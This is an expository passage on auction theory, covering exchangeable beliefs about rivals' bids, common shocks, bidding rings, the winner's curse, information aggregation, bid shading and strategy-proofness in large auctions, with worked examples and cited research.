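A bidder can't justify using a single G just because she cannot tell her rivals apart. That makes her beliefs about their bids exchangeable, meaning that the joint distribution would be the same if the rivals swapped names. The ten rivals with a common shock are also exchangeable, and using a single G for them gives an answer that is wrong by a factor of six.

Bruno de Finetti worked out in the 1930s what exchangeability does imply. As Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, state his theorem, an infinite sequence of yes-or-no outcomes is exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of sequences that are each independent and identically distributed. Here, the outcomes are whether each rival bids at most b. The theorem says that there is a hidden factor θ such that, once θ is fixed, each rival independently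 does so with the same probability G_θ(b). Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage later extended the theorem to much more general outcomes, including the bids themselves. The probability that r rivals all bid at most b is therefore

E[G_θ(b)^r],

where E denotes the average over θ. By Jensen's inequality, this is at least G(b)^r, where G is the average of the G_θ. With two or more rivals, the two are equal only if G_θ(b) is the same in every state, ignoring states of probability zero.

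Exchangeability thus justifies one G for each state of the hidden factor. Using one G for all states also requires that nothing shared by the rivals shifts their bids. In a one-shot auction, this holds if types are independent. In repeated auctions, the usual argument for it is propagation of chaos, the result that a few agents from a large interacting population become nearly independent as the population grows.

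The hidden factor can simply be the share of rivals who would bid at most b if the sequence continued forever; it need not be an event that anyone could name. A bidder could learn G_θ for a given day from many bids in the same auction, but a bid landscape that pools quiet and busy days shows her only the average, 0.7. To detect the common shock, she needs to look at pairs of bids from the same auction. Two rivals both bid less than b in 53% of auctions, compared with 49% if their bids were independent.

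### Rivals from a finite population

De Finetti's theorem requires a sequence that could be extended indefinitely, but real populations of bidders are finite. Suppose a bidder knows that five of her ten rivals are weak and five are strong, but not which are which. Their bids are then exchangeable, and each rival bids less than b with probability 0.7. She has to beat all ten, so not knowing which are strong leaves her chance of winning with b at 1.8%. If the bids were independent and identically distributed given some hidden factor, that chance would be at least 2.8% by Jensen's inequality, so no such factor can explain them. Persi Diaconis gave a smaller example, equivalent to two rivals of whom exactly one, chosen at random, always bids more than b.

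The theorem is nearly true, however, for a few rivals from a large exchangeable population. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, proved this by comparing draws from an urn with and without replacement. Here the urn contains the bids of all n potential rivals, and exchangeability means that the bids of the r rivals in one auction are like r random draws without replacement. Draws with replacement would be independent, and the distribution of bids in the urn would take the place of G_θ.

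The two procedures differ only if drawing with replacement picks someone twice. As Bobkov (2005), in *Generalized Symmetric Polynomials and an Approximate De Finetti Representation*, writes the result, no event's probability can differ between the true distribution and the mixture by more than

1 − n! / (n^r · (n − r)!),

which is at most r(r − 1)/(2n). If each bid can have only c different outcomes, the difference is also at most cr/n. (Diaconis and Freedman define distance as twice the largest difference in probability, so the bounds in their paper are r(r − 1)/n and 2cr/n.)

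For ten rivals from a population of 1,000, the general bound is 0.044. To find her chance of winning with b, a bidder needs to know only whether each rival bids less than b, so c = 2 and the bound is 0.02. That is still large compared with the win probability of 0.028, and Diaconis and Freedman show that bounds of this kind cannot shrink any faster as n grows.

The actual error is much smaller here. If exactly 700 of the 1,000 would bid less than b, the probability that ten random rivals all do so is 2.77%, compared with 2.82% if their bids were independent. For a single item, the true probability is never higher than the mixture's, because each rival who bids less than b leaves fewer such people to draw from. With several units, the true probability can be higher or lower.

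A proportional bound is more informative when probabilities are small. Ye, Bergh and Datta (2026) prove in *Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure* that, for a suitable mixture, the mixture's probability of any event is at least 1 − ε times the true probability, where ε is at most cr/n. For ten rivals from 1,000, the true chance of winning one of several units is at most about 2% higher than the mixture's. The bound from Gavalakis and colleagues is 4.6%, and it loosens faster as the number of rivals grows. Both bounds limit only how far the mixture can understate a probability, so they do not protect a bidder against overconfidence. Still, the finite population matters far less in this example than a common shock that multiplies the win probability by six.

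### Conditioning on the shared factor

The remedy for a common shock is a separate G_θ for each state. If all the bidders can see the state, each state is a separate auction with its own consistency condition. *Identification and Estimation in Highway Procurement Auctions Under Unobserved Auction Heterogeneity* (Krasnokutskaya, 2004) models road maintenance contracts in Michigan this way. A firm's cost is the product of a common component, which all the bidders know, and an individual component, which only the firm knows. If the common component doubles, so does every equilibrium bid. Firms therefore need to work out the bidding rules for only one standard project and can scale the bids up or down for others.

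Estimating mark-ups is harder for a researcher who cannot see the common component of costs. If she treats all the variation in bids as private information, firms appear to face very widely spread rival bids. A firm would then lose few contracts by asking for a little more, so the researcher infers large mark-ups over cost. Krasnokutskaya estimates an average mark-up of 7% when she models the common component and 15% when she assumes independent costs, a difference of $61,000. Allowing costs to be correlated without modelling the common component gives 11%. She separates the two components using the joint distribution of two bids on the same project. In the published version, *Identification and Estimation of Auction Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2011), she estimates that private information accounts for only 34% of the variation in costs, so shared factors seem to matter more than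 private ones in this market.

If the bidders cannot see the state either, a bidder's own value is evidence about it. Suppose she has a high value, one at which she would normally bid more than b. If she is like her rivals, this happens with probability 0.1 on quiet days and 0.5 on busy days. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is a busy day is 5/6, and her chance of winning with b falls from 17.5% to 5.9%. With a low value, it rises to 22.4%. In general, she should choose b to maximise

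(v − b) · E[G_θ(b)^(n−1) | v],

where the average uses the probabilities of the states given her value v.

She can't avoid the hidden factor by calculating a single G conditional on her value. With a high value, she believes each rival bids less than b with probability 0.567. Raising this to the tenth power gives a 0.3% chance that all ten bid less than b, but the correct figure is 5.9%. The shortcut works if her value reveals the state, as the value of 0.8 did on a busy day. It also works if her own value is all that links the rivals' bids, for example because each received a separate leak about it.

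Conditioning on her own type therefore requires a bidder to know much more than the original formula did. She needs to know G_θ for every state, how likely each state is and how her value depends on the state. All the G_θ must also come from the same bidding rule, since bidders can't adjust their bids to a state they can't see. This is feasible with two kinds of day, but with many shared factors the mean-field approach loses much of its simplicity.

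### Bidding rings

Rivals who collude deliberately make their bids dependent. If ten rivals each bid less than b with probability 0.7, the probability that b wins can be anything from zero to 70%. It is zero if exactly three of the ten bid more than b in every auction, and 70% if the ten always bid all below b or all above it. A ring whose members take turns to bid high can push the probability towards zero. A ring that submits "phantom" bids just below its one serious bid, to look competitive, can push it towards 70%.

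Bajari and Ye use this dependence to look for bidding rings. In their model of competition, bids are independent after controlling for everything the firms publicly know about costs, such as each firm's distance from the project. Bids are also conditionally exchangeable, so if two firms swapped cost characteristics, they would swap bid distributions too. A firm should therefore respond to its competitors' costs but not to their identities. Most firms in the road-sealing data passed both tests. Two pairs of firms failed at least one test, and both pairs included Astech, whose owner had received a prison sentence for rigging bids in the 1980s.

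That looks suspicious, but Bajari and Ye compared competition with collusion by either pair and found that competition had a posterior probability close to 1. Collusion would have implied mark-ups much higher than two industry experts had considered plausible. The result depends heavily on the experts' judgement, and Bajari and Ye do not regard it as proof.

If outsiders know who belongs to a ring, they can treat it as one bidder. In an efficient ring, the members compare values beforehand and only the one with the highest value bids seriously. Suppose five of the ten rivals form such a ring, and R is the distribution of its serious bid. An outsider who bids b then wins with probability 0.7⁵R(b), or about 0.17R(b). If the serious bid were distributed like the highest of five competing bids, R(b) would also be 0.7⁵, and her chance would still be 2.8%. But the ring's members no longer compete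 with each other, so they can bid less, which raises R(b) and her chance of winning. Phantom bids should not count. If she includes them in her estimate of G and still counts ten rivals, she misjudges both how high a typical serious rival bids and how many serious rivals there are.

Outsiders often do not know which firms belong to a ring, and a clever ring can be impossible to detect from bids alone. In Bajari and Ye's example, every firm belongs to the ring, and each calculates its competitive bid and then asks for 10% more. These bids pass every test of competition. They also remain independent, so a newcomer could still multiply the firms' separate probabilities to find her chance of winning. But the bids do not satisfy the consistency condition, because each firm could earn more by undercutting the others.

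## Auctions where rivals know something about the item's value

With private values, a rival's information matters to a bidder only because it affects the rival's bid. In an auction for an oil lease, a rival may also know something about how much oil there is, which affects what the lease is worth to the bidder. Economists call values "common" if the item is worth the same to everyone, and "interdependent" if its value to one bidder depends on what others know. The general model in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) allows for both, because the winner's payoff can depend on her own preferences, those of others and the item's quality.

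In such auctions, a bidder can have a correct G and still lose money. Suppose an item is worth 10 or 2 with equal probability, and an uninformed bidder considers bidding 5 in a first-price auction. Her rivals know more and bid higher when the item is good, so a bid of 5 wins with probability 0.2 if the item is worth 10 and 0.8 if it is worth 2, or half the time overall. Four-fifths of her wins occur when the item is worth 2, so its expected value given that she wins is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. Her expected payoff is therefore 0.5 × (3.6 − 5) = −0.7. If she instead used the item's average value of 6, she would wrongly expect a gain of 0.5 × (6 − 5) = 0.5.

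Capen, Clapp and Campbell described the winner's curse in auctions of oil and gas leases, where "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize" (quoted in *On Competitive Bidding*). Even if a company's estimates are right on average, they are therefore too high on average for the leases it wins. Thaler (1988) separates two versions of the curse. In one, the winner pays more than the item is worth. In the milder one, the item is worth less than she estimated, though she may still make a profit. A careful bidder can avoid losing money on average by bidding less, but her winning estimates will still tend to be too high.

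*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models people who make this mistake. Bidders in the model correctly predict the distribution of rivals' bids but underestimate how closely those bids are related to what the rivals know. A parameter χ measures the mistake, from 0 for a fully rational bidder to 1 for one who ignores the relationship entirely. In the example, a bidder thinks the item is worth 3.6 + 2.4χ if she wins, so a bid of 5 looks profitable to her if χ is above about 0.58. Eyster and Rabin also prove that the mistake is harmless when nobody's payoff depends on anyone else's type, which is why it did not matter under private values. With common values and many bidders, the average winning bid exceeds the item's average value. Every χ between 0 and 0.6 fits the data better than full rationality in all the experiments they analyse, except for one condition in one experiment.

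### A joint belief about values and bids

The remedy is to hold a belief about the state and the rivals' bids together. Let x be a bidder's type, which is now a signal such as a geologist's estimate, and let v_θ be the item's value in state θ. If rivals bid independently once θ is fixed, she should choose b to maximise

E[(v_θ − b) · G_θ(b)^(n−1) | x].

Here v − b has to be inside the average because the state affects the item's value as well as the bidder's chance of winning. With a common shock to private values, it was outside because the state affected only her chance of winning. In the example, the formula correctly gives 0.5 × 0.2 × (10 − 5) + 0.5 × 0.8 × (2 − 5) = −0.7.

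The bidder still faces a single-person decision problem, and for each bid she needs only two numbers, the probability of winning and the expected value given a win. A company that had bid on many similar leases could estimate both from its own records if it compared cases in which its signal was similar. As with a hidden common shock, a single bidding rule has to generate the right G_θ in every state.

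Barelli and Govindan (2024), in *Existence of monotone equilibria in large double auctions*, use the same kind of payoff for markets in which both buyers and sellers bid. For each state, they multiply the probability of trading by the value minus the expected price, then average over the states. The average has to use each state's expected price because the price also tends to be higher when the item is good.

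This works only if θ captures everything that links the item's value to the rivals' bids. If the item is worth the average of all the bidders' estimates, for instance, a high rival bid suggests a higher value even when θ is known. The bidder then needs the joint distribution of the value and the highest rival bid, which G_θ alone does not provide.

### One item and many informed bidders

If thousands of bidders each know a little about an item's value, the price might reveal what they know collectively. *A bidding model of perfect competition* (Wilson, 1977) proves that in a first-price auction of a single item, the winning bid converges to the true value as the number of bidders grows. The proof assumes that bidders are alike, that their signals are independent given the item's value, and that those signals satisfy strong conditions.

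*A Convergence Theorem for Competitive Bidding with Differential Information* (Milgrom, 1979) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the winning bid to converge in probability to the item's value. Roughly, for any two possible values, there must be signals that favour the higher one arbitrarily strongly. This can hold even if no bidder knows the value. For example, if signals equal the value plus normally distributed noise, every signal is compatible with every value, but a high enough signal makes any given lower value arbitrarily improbable relative to a higher one.

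The condition fails if even the best signal is only moderately convincing. Suppose signals lie between 0 and 1, with density 1/2 + x if the item is worth 10 and 3/2 − x if it is worth 2. The best signal, x = 1, is three times as likely when the item is worth 10 as when it is worth 2, so a bidder who receives it thinks the item is worth 8 on average, before allowing for what she would learn from winning. With many bidders, the highest signal is close to 1 in both cases. Even with a million bidders, someone who knew the bidding rule and saw the winning bid could guess the item's value correctly only about 69% of the time. The winning bid therefore can't be close to the item's value in both cases.

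More bidders can even make the price less informative. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026), in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*, show that this happens when supply is fixed and each signal is the value plus an exponentially distributed error. This error is never negative, so the lowest signals are the most informative, and each extra bidder moves the price further from them. With normal or logistic errors, an extra bidder always makes the price more informative.

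Even where Milgrom's condition holds, the price may be inaccurate in practice when only one item is sold. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, the highest signal has a standard deviation of 0.43 among a hundred bidders and 0.35 among a thousand, compared with about 0.13 and 0.04 for the median signal.

### Many units

Pesendorfer and Swinkels (1997), in *The Loser's Curse and Information Aggregation in Common Value Auctions*, let supply grow along with the number of bidders. In their model, n bidders compete for k units that all have the same unknown value. Each bidder wants one unit, and every winner pays the highest losing bid. Signals are independent given the value, and a higher signal suggests a higher value. The price converges in probability to the true value if and only if both k and the number of losers, n − k, grow without limit.

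In equilibrium, each bidder bids what the item would be worth on average if the kth-highest rival signal were equal to her own. She would then be on the border between winning and losing. Harstad, Pekeč and Tsetlin (2005), in *Information Aggregation in Auctions with an Unknown Number of Bidders*, give an example in which this rule is easy to calculate. Signals are uniform between v − 1/2 and v + 1/2, where v is the unknown value, and a quarter of the bidders win. In a large auction, the bidder on the border has a signal of v + 1/4, because a quarter of all signals are higher. A bidder with signal x who imagines herself there infers that the item is worth x − 1/4, and bids that. (The example leaves out signals near the ends of the range.)

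If three-quarters of the bidders won, the signal on the border would be v − 1/4, so a bidder with signal x would bid x + 1/4, which is more than her own estimate. When most bidders win, losing suggests that the others had more favorable information about the item. Pesendorfer and Swinkels call this the loser's curse, and it raises bids, while the winner's curse lowers them.

The example satisfies the consistency condition. When a quarter of bidders win, bids are uniform between v − 3/4 and v + 1/4, so the cut-off that a quarter of them exceed is v. But every unit then costs what it is worth, so a bidder makes no profit no matter what she bids. Any bidding rule that produced a cut-off of v in every state would therefore also satisfy the condition. The auction with finitely many bidders has only one symmetric equilibrium, because small profits and losses that disappear in the limit eliminate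 the other bidding rules. A related problem is that if information is costly, bidders would not pay a geologist when the price was going to reveal the value anyway, but if none of them did, the price could not reveal it.

Both k and n − k have to grow because the price depends on the signal at the border between winners and losers, and averaging makes that signal predictable in each state only if there are many signals on both sides of it. In the earlier example with densities 1/2 + x and 3/2 − x, someone who saw the lowest winning bid could guess the state correctly 69% of the time with one unit for sale and 96% with ten.

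Di Tillio and colleagues show that the "only if" part of the theorem depends on ruling out very convincing signals. When both k and n − k grow, the price reveals the value as long as different values produce different signal distributions. When k stays bounded, the price still reveals the value if Milgrom's condition holds. When n − k stays bounded, the price reveals the value if sufficiently low signals can be equally convincing. With normal noise, the price therefore reveals the value however supply grows, but with logistic noise both k and n − k have to grow.

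### When large auctions still get the price wrong

Pesendorfer and Swinkels assume that bidders know n and k. Harstad and colleagues keep k known but let the number of bidders be either 4k or 8k, with equal probability. A bidder would bid x − 1/4 if she knew there were 4k bidders and x − 3/8 if she knew there were 8k. Without knowing, she gives the larger auction twice the weight because she is a participant, so she bids x − 1/3. The price is then v − 1/12 with 4k bidders and v + 1/24 with 8k, however large k is. The seller can remove this error by promising to sell to a fixed fraction of the bidders. The bidders then know where the border between winners and losers is, even though they know neither n nor k.

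The theorem also depends on winners paying a uniform price. *On the Informational Inefficiency of Discriminatory Price Auctions* (Jackson and Kremer, 2004) gives an example in which half the bidders win, the value v is uniform between 0 and 1, and signals are uniform between 0 and v. Under a uniform price, a bidder with signal x bids 2x in the limit, and the price is v. If winners pay their own bids, a bidder bids 4x/3 for signals up to 0.5 and 2/3 for any higher signal. The median signal is v/2, which never exceeds 0.5, so a bidder with a signal above 0.5 is certain to win and has no reason to bid more than 2/3. When the item is worth 1, every winner pays 2/3. The seller's average revenue is a little over 0.43 per unit, compared with 0.5 under a uniform price.

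A price can be informative without being equal to the value. In this example, the lowest winning bid is 2v/3, so anyone who knows the bidding rule can calculate v exactly. Di Tillio and colleagues ask whether the price is informative in this sense, and their results cover auctions in which winners pay their own bids. Jackson and Kremer regard this as a weak form of revelation because the observer has to extract the information. A seller who cares about revenue is concerned instead that winners pay too little.

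Atakan and Ekmekci (2012), in *Auctions, Actions, and the Failure of Information Aggregation*, describe a more surprising failure, which can arise when winners must choose how to use what they buy. Suppose farmers buy parcels of land in a uniform-price auction and then plant either wheat or rice. The state is which crop will pay better, and the farmers don't know it. In one equilibrium, farmers with a range of signals all make the same bid, which sets the price. There isn't enough land for all of them, so a lottery decides who gets it. The odds of winning the lottery depend on the state, so winning is evidence about which crop to plant. A farmer who bid more would be certain to get land but would lose that evidence. The farmers therefore don't raise their bids, even though they make a profit at this price, and the price reveals nothing about the state however many farmers there are. Atakan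 and Ekmekci show that the price cannot fully reveal the state in any symmetric equilibrium in which bids never fall as signals rise.

In these models, signals are ranked from bad news to good news. Siga and Mihm (2021), in *Information aggregation in competitive markets*, drop this assumption in a market with a continuum of traders. In their example, an asset's value depends on two inputs, each at level 1, 2 or 3, and each trader receives a high or low signal about only one of them. There are enough units for half the traders, so the price is the median bid. If the value is the ordinary average of the inputs, the price can equal the value in every state. But if the inputs are complements and the value is their harmonic mean, the asset is worth 2 when the inputs are (2, 2) and only 1.5 when they are (3, 1) or (1, 3).

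The proportions of traders who receive each signal at (2, 2) are halfway between the proportions at (3, 1) and (1, 3). Whatever rule the traders use, the bid distribution G at (2, 2) is therefore the average of those at the other two states. If the median bid is 1.5 in both other states, it is also 1.5 at (2, 2), where it should be 2. Siga and Mihm show that prices can reveal values exactly when a condition they call betweenness holds. It rules out cases like this, where the signal proportions in one state are a mixture of those in states with lower values. The condition almost always holds if there are at least as many possible signals as states, but it is restrictive if there are fewer.

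### Replacing the auction with a continuum economy

Many of these results concern bidders who want one unit each. *Efficiency and information aggregation in large uniform-price auctions* (Bodoh-Creed, 2013) allows arbitrary preferences for multiple units and interdependent values. It approximates the auction with an exchange economy that has a continuum of participants, none of whom can move the price. If preferences, information and other parts of the model satisfy certain continuity conditions, equilibrium strategies in the auction converge to those in the continuum economy as the number of bidders grows. The price comes to reflect the bidders' dispersed information, and the allocation becomes approximately efficient. An earlier version, *Approximation of Large Games with Applications to Uniform Price Auctions* (Bodoh-Creed, 2012), includes bidders for whom units are complements, but states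 the efficiency result only for private values or single-unit demand.

In the continuum, the joint belief is much simpler because each state θ has its own predictable cut-off c(θ). A bidder who wants one unit wins with a bid of b if c(θ) is below b, so she doesn't need the rest of G_θ.

Such an approximation requires some form of continuity. Suppose a hundred bidders compete for fifty units, winners pay the highest losing bid, and everyone bids either 2 or 10. The price is 2 if fifty of them bid 10, but rises to 10 if one more does. The same jump would occur with a million bidders and half a million units, so a single bidder can have a large effect on the price however large the market is. If bids were spread continuously around the cut-off, one bidder could move the price only slightly.

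Standard convergence arguments show that if equilibria of larger and larger auctions approach a limit, that limit is an equilibrium of the continuum model. Applying a solution of the continuum model to a real auction requires the converse, that a large auction has an equilibrium near that solution. Reny and Perry (2006), in *Toward a Strategic Foundation for Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, proved this for double auctions with interdependent values in which bids must be multiples of a fixed increment. If the increment is small enough and there are enough traders, the auction has an equilibrium close to the continuum model's fully revealing one, in which traders correctly infer the state from the price. Barelli and Govindan give a shorter proof under weaker assumptions.

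Both proofs require traders to differ only in their signals and in whether they are buying or selling. *Strategic Foundations of Efficient Rational Expectations*, by Barelli, Govindan and Wilson, shows that auctions can fail to match the revealing equilibrium if traders differ too much, even when there are infinitely many of them. Suppose half the bidders value an item at 10 in the good state and 2 in the bad state, while the other half value it at 6 and 5. There are enough units for half the bidders, who must all bid without knowing the state. Efficiency requires the first group to win in the good state, at a price of at least 6, and the second group to win in the bad state, at a price of at most 5. But any bid from the first group that wins at 6 or more in the good state also wins at 5 or less in the bad state.

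## Many units for sale: how one bid's effect on the price fades

In a continuum economy no bidder can move the price, but in an actual auction the price is usually somebody's bid, and that bidder could have changed it. A price-taking bidder bids as if her own bid could not change the cut-off or the price. With private values and one unit per bidder, her loss from this mistake is easy to calculate.

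### When a bid sets the price

Suppose n bidders each want one unit, k units are for sale, and every winner pays the lowest winning bid. A bidder sets the price if exactly k − 1 rivals bid more than she does. If more do, she loses, and if fewer do, she wins but another bidder sets the price.

Suppose she raises her bid from b by a small amount ε. This makes a difference only if k − 1 rivals bid well above b and none of the other n − k bids more than b + ε. If all n − k bid less than b, she would have won anyway and now pays ε more. If one of them bids between b and b + ε, she wins a unit that she would have lost, which is worth v − b to her. The probability that k − 1 rivals bid more is a common factor and cancels. What remains is G(b)^(n−k) for the costly event and (n − k)g(b)ε · G(b)^(n−k−1) for the profitable one. At her best bid, the expected cost and gain are equal, so

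v − b = G(b) / ((n − k) · g(b)).

This is the equation for a first-price auction with n − k rivals in place of n − 1. When k = 1, the lowest winning bid is the only winning bid, and the two auctions are the same.

If values are uniform between 0 and 1 and everyone bids the same fraction of her value, G(b)/g(b) equals b. The equation becomes v − b = b/(n − k), so the equilibrium bid is v(n − k)/(n − k + 1). A price-taking bidder would bid v. The last two columns of the table describe a bidder with a value of 0.5 whose rivals all bid their full values. They show how often she would set the price if she also bid her full value, and how much she would gain by shading instead.

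| Bidders n | Units k | Equilibrium bid | Price-taking bid | Chance of setting the price | Gain from shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.833v | v | 25% | 0.0101 (42%) |
| 100 | 50 | 0.980v | v | 8.0% | 0.00039 (2.5%) |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.998v | v | 2.5% | 0.000013 (0.2%) |

Price-taking is an expensive mistake with ten bidders but hardly matters with a thousand. Each tenfold increase in n cuts the best amount of shading by a factor of about ten and the chance that shading saves money by a factor of about three, so the gain from shading falls roughly thirtyfold. This is faster than the 1/√n rate in the general guarantee.

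A large n is not enough, however, because the equation contains n − k, the number of losers. If a thousand bidders compete for 999 units, each bids half her value, just as two bidders would in a first-price auction.

In this example, shading does not affect who gets the units. All bidders use the same increasing bidding rule, so the k bidders with the highest values still win. The average price is (n − k)/(n + 1), the same as if winners paid the highest losing bid. Under that pricing rule, as in a second-price auction, a bidder who wants one unit has no reason to shade.

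### Bidders who want several units

Charging the highest losing bid does not remove the incentive to shade if a bidder wants several units. Suppose each of her rivals wants one unit, and she bids b for a jth unit that she values at v. If b is the highest losing bid, she wins j − 1 units, so raising b by ε costs her (j − 1)ε. If the lowest winning rival bid is just above b, raising her bid wins her the jth unit. The same kind of calculation as before gives

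v − b = (j − 1) · (1 − G(b)) / ((k − j + 1) · g(b)).

The bidder bids her full value for her first unit (j = 1). Suppose a second unit is worth 0.5 to her and rivals' bids are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. She bids 0.333 for that second unit if five units are for sale, 0.490 if there are fifty, and 0.499 if there are five hundred.

The incentive does not fade if her demand grows along with the supply. If she would already win a tenth of all the units and is bidding for one more, again worth 0.5 to her, she bids about 0.44 however large the auction is. Baisa and Burkett point out in *Large Auctions with a Large Bidder* that the standard results for large auctions assume every bidder wants a negligible share of the supply. So those results don't apply directly to a bond auction in which one bank buys a tenth of the issue.

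### Double auctions

Shading can prevent worthwhile trades when sellers have private values too. Suppose a buyer values an item at 0.52 and a seller values it at 0.50. If the buyer shades her bid to 0.49, they may fail to trade even though both could have gained.

Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, study a market in which n buyers each want one item and n sellers each have one to sell. Values are private and independent, with one distribution for buyers and another for sellers. The price is the (n + 1)th lowest of the 2n bids and offers. Buyers who bid at least the price buy from sellers who asked for less than the price. A seller's offer therefore never sets the price at which she trades, so her dominant strategy is to ask for exactly what the item is worth to her. A buyer's bid can set the price she pays, so she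 shades it below what the item is worth to her.

If a buyer raises her bid slightly, she may overtake a seller's offer or another buyer's bid and so obtain an item. She may also raise the price she pays, if her own bid sets it. At her best bid these effects balance. Ignoring the chance of overtaking another buyer leaves an upper bound on how much she shades,

v − b ≤ M / (n · f(b) · K).

Here f is the density of sellers' values, and M is the probability that her bid sets the price. K is the probability that a particular seller's offer would set the price if that offer were just above b. Satterthwaite and Williams prove that the ratio of M to K stays bounded as the market grows, so shading is at most a constant times 1/n, written O(1/n). This holds in every equilibrium in which all buyers use the same strategy. For instance, if all values are uniform between 0 and 1, buyers can bid nv/(n +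 1) in equilibrium. Numerical examples suggest that six buyers and six sellers can realise almost all the possible gains from trade.

*Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams, 1994) studies a market in which buyers and sellers can both influence the price, and both misreport their values. The misreporting is again O(1/n), but the resulting inefficiency is only O(1/n²), because misreporting prevents a trade only if the buyer's and seller's values are within about 1/n of each other. Such trades make up about 1/n of the total, and each is worth only about 1/n. With ten times as many traders, the bound on the share of gains lost is therefore a hundred times smaller. *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 2002) shows that no other plausible mechanism reduces inefficiency at a faster rate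 when each is judged by its least favourable environment at each market size.

These rates rely on strong assumptions about symmetry and independence. Cripps and Swinkels (2006), in *Efficiency of large double auctions*, drop most of them. In their model, traders can have different value distributions, own or want several units, and participate at random. Their values can also be correlated, as long as they satisfy a very mild condition known as "a little independence". Inefficiency still disappears at the rate 1/n^(2−α) for any α above zero, almost as fast as 1/n².

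Correlation does little to undermine price-taking here, even though a common shock can ruin a bidder's estimate of her chance of winning. A shock that moves everyone's bids together makes the price harder to predict, but it doesn't give any one trader more influence over it. A trader can therefore be right to treat the price as given even when her forecast of it is badly wrong.

The result covers all "nontrivial" equilibria. The qualification is needed because double auctions can also have an equilibrium in which every buyer bids zero, every seller asks for the maximum, and nobody trades. No single trader can gain by deviating from this equilibrium, however many traders there are.

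### Why noise matters

Both equations for shading have g(b) in the denominator, so they imply little shading only if rivals' bids are reasonably dense around b. *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* (Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues, 2015) repeats an example from Jeroen Swinkels in which there is a gap in the bids. There are k units and k bidders, each of whom wants up to two units. Each bidder draws two values independently and uniformly between 2 and 3. The larger is her value for a first unit, and the smaller is the value a second would add. Winners pay the highest losing bid.

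In one equilibrium, every bidder bids her full value for a first unit and zero for a second, and each gets one unit free. To win a second unit, a bidder would have to outbid someone else's first bid, which is at least 2. That bid would become the highest losing bid and set the price, so she would pay at least 4 for her two units. The extra unit is worth at most 3 to her, so she is better off with one. The average value of an allocated unit is 2.67, compared with about 2.75 if the units went to those who valued them most. The loss is only 3%, but it is no smaller with a million bidders, because a single higher second bid can still raise the price from zero to 2.

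This equilibrium requires exactly as many serious bids as units. Suppose each bidder independently fails to turn up with probability 10%. With a hundred bidders and a hundred units, someone who bids 2 for a second unit gets it free unless all 99 of her rivals turn up. The probability that they all do is about 0.003%. Everyone would therefore want to bid for a second unit, so the original bids are no longer an equilibrium.

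Swinkels (2001), in *Efficiency of Large Private Value Auctions*, extends this reasoning to auctions with uncertain supply and demand, bidders with different value distributions, and bidders who want several units. Equilibria are generally inefficient in finite auctions, but they become arbitrarily close to efficient as the auction grows, under both uniform-price and pay-your-bid rules.

Feldman and colleagues extend the uniform-price result to several goods sold in separate, simultaneous auctions. Bidders can want up to a fixed number of units of each good, and can value goods more in combination than separately, though they can't express this in their bids. If each bidder fails to turn up with some constant probability, every Bayes-Nash equilibrium achieves at least 1 − O(1/√n) of the greatest possible total value. This rate is slower than in the double auctions, but the result covers much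 more complicated preferences.

The proof by Feldman and colleagues is close to a mean-field argument. They suppose each bidder has the "delusion" that she can buy as many units as she wants at the price that would have prevailed without her. In reality, she has to displace other winning bids, and the more units she wants, the higher the bids she must beat. But random participation makes the distributions of all these bids almost identical in a large auction, so her imagined payoff is close to her true payoff. They use the delusion only as a tool in the proof, but note that if bidders really thought this way, the result would be an approximate equilibrium of the actual auction.

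Uncertain supply can also remove bad equilibria, including some in which each bidder wants only one unit. Suppose there are 100 units, 100 bidders who value a unit at 1, and 100 who value it at 10. The low-value bidders all bid 10 and the high-value bidders all bid zero. If winners pay the highest losing bid, the low-value bidders get the units free. A high-value bidder could win only by displacing one of them, which would raise the price to 10 and leave her no profit. Cole and Tao (2018), in *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency*, call this kind of equilibrium "bullying". It requires exactly as many units as bullies. If there might be only 99 units, a low-value bidder who bids 10 risks paying 10 for a unit she values at 1.

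Cole and Tao use uncertain supply in auctions of several goods. Bidders report their values for bundles, and the auctioneer computes prices that balance supply and demand. The goods must be substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one good never reduces demand for another. If the number of copies of each good is binomial, like the number of heads in n coin tosses, equilibria achieve at least 1 − O(log n/√n) of the greatest possible total value. The number of goods and the number of units each bidder wants must stay bounded.

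Which kind of noise helps depends on the auction's rules. When each good has its own separate auction, Feldman and colleagues show that uncertain supply can leave a permanent loss, because bidders must decide which goods to pursue before they know which will be plentiful, and some guess wrong. Cole and Tao's auctioneer avoids this problem because he knows everyone's reported values for all the bundles and can adjust the allocation to the actual supply. In a third format, where bidders seek overlapping bundles and the auctioneer accepts the highest bids first, Feldman and colleagues find that random participation is not enough, but uncertain supply helps. One absent bidder can set off a chain of changes in who gets which bundle.

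Some noise of this kind seems realistic in most large markets. An advertiser doesn't know exactly how many people will visit a website tomorrow or which competitors will bid to reach them. Even when a government announces how many bonds it will sell, investors don't know exactly who will bid.

### Strategy-proofness in the large

An auction is "strategy-proof" if truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. Neither a first-price auction nor a uniform-price auction in which bidders want several units is strategy-proof, but the problem becomes less serious in the uniform-price auction as the auction grows. Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, propose a weaker standard that the uniform-price auction meets and the first-price auction does not.

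Suppose a bidder's rivals submit reports drawn independently from a distribution with "full support", meaning that every possible report has positive probability. An auction is strategy-proof in the large if, for every such distribution and every ε above zero, truthful reporting comes within ε of the best possible payoff once there are enough bidders. How many bidders are enough may depend on the distribution. The model has finitely many types, and a bidder's payoff depends only on her own type and what she receives.

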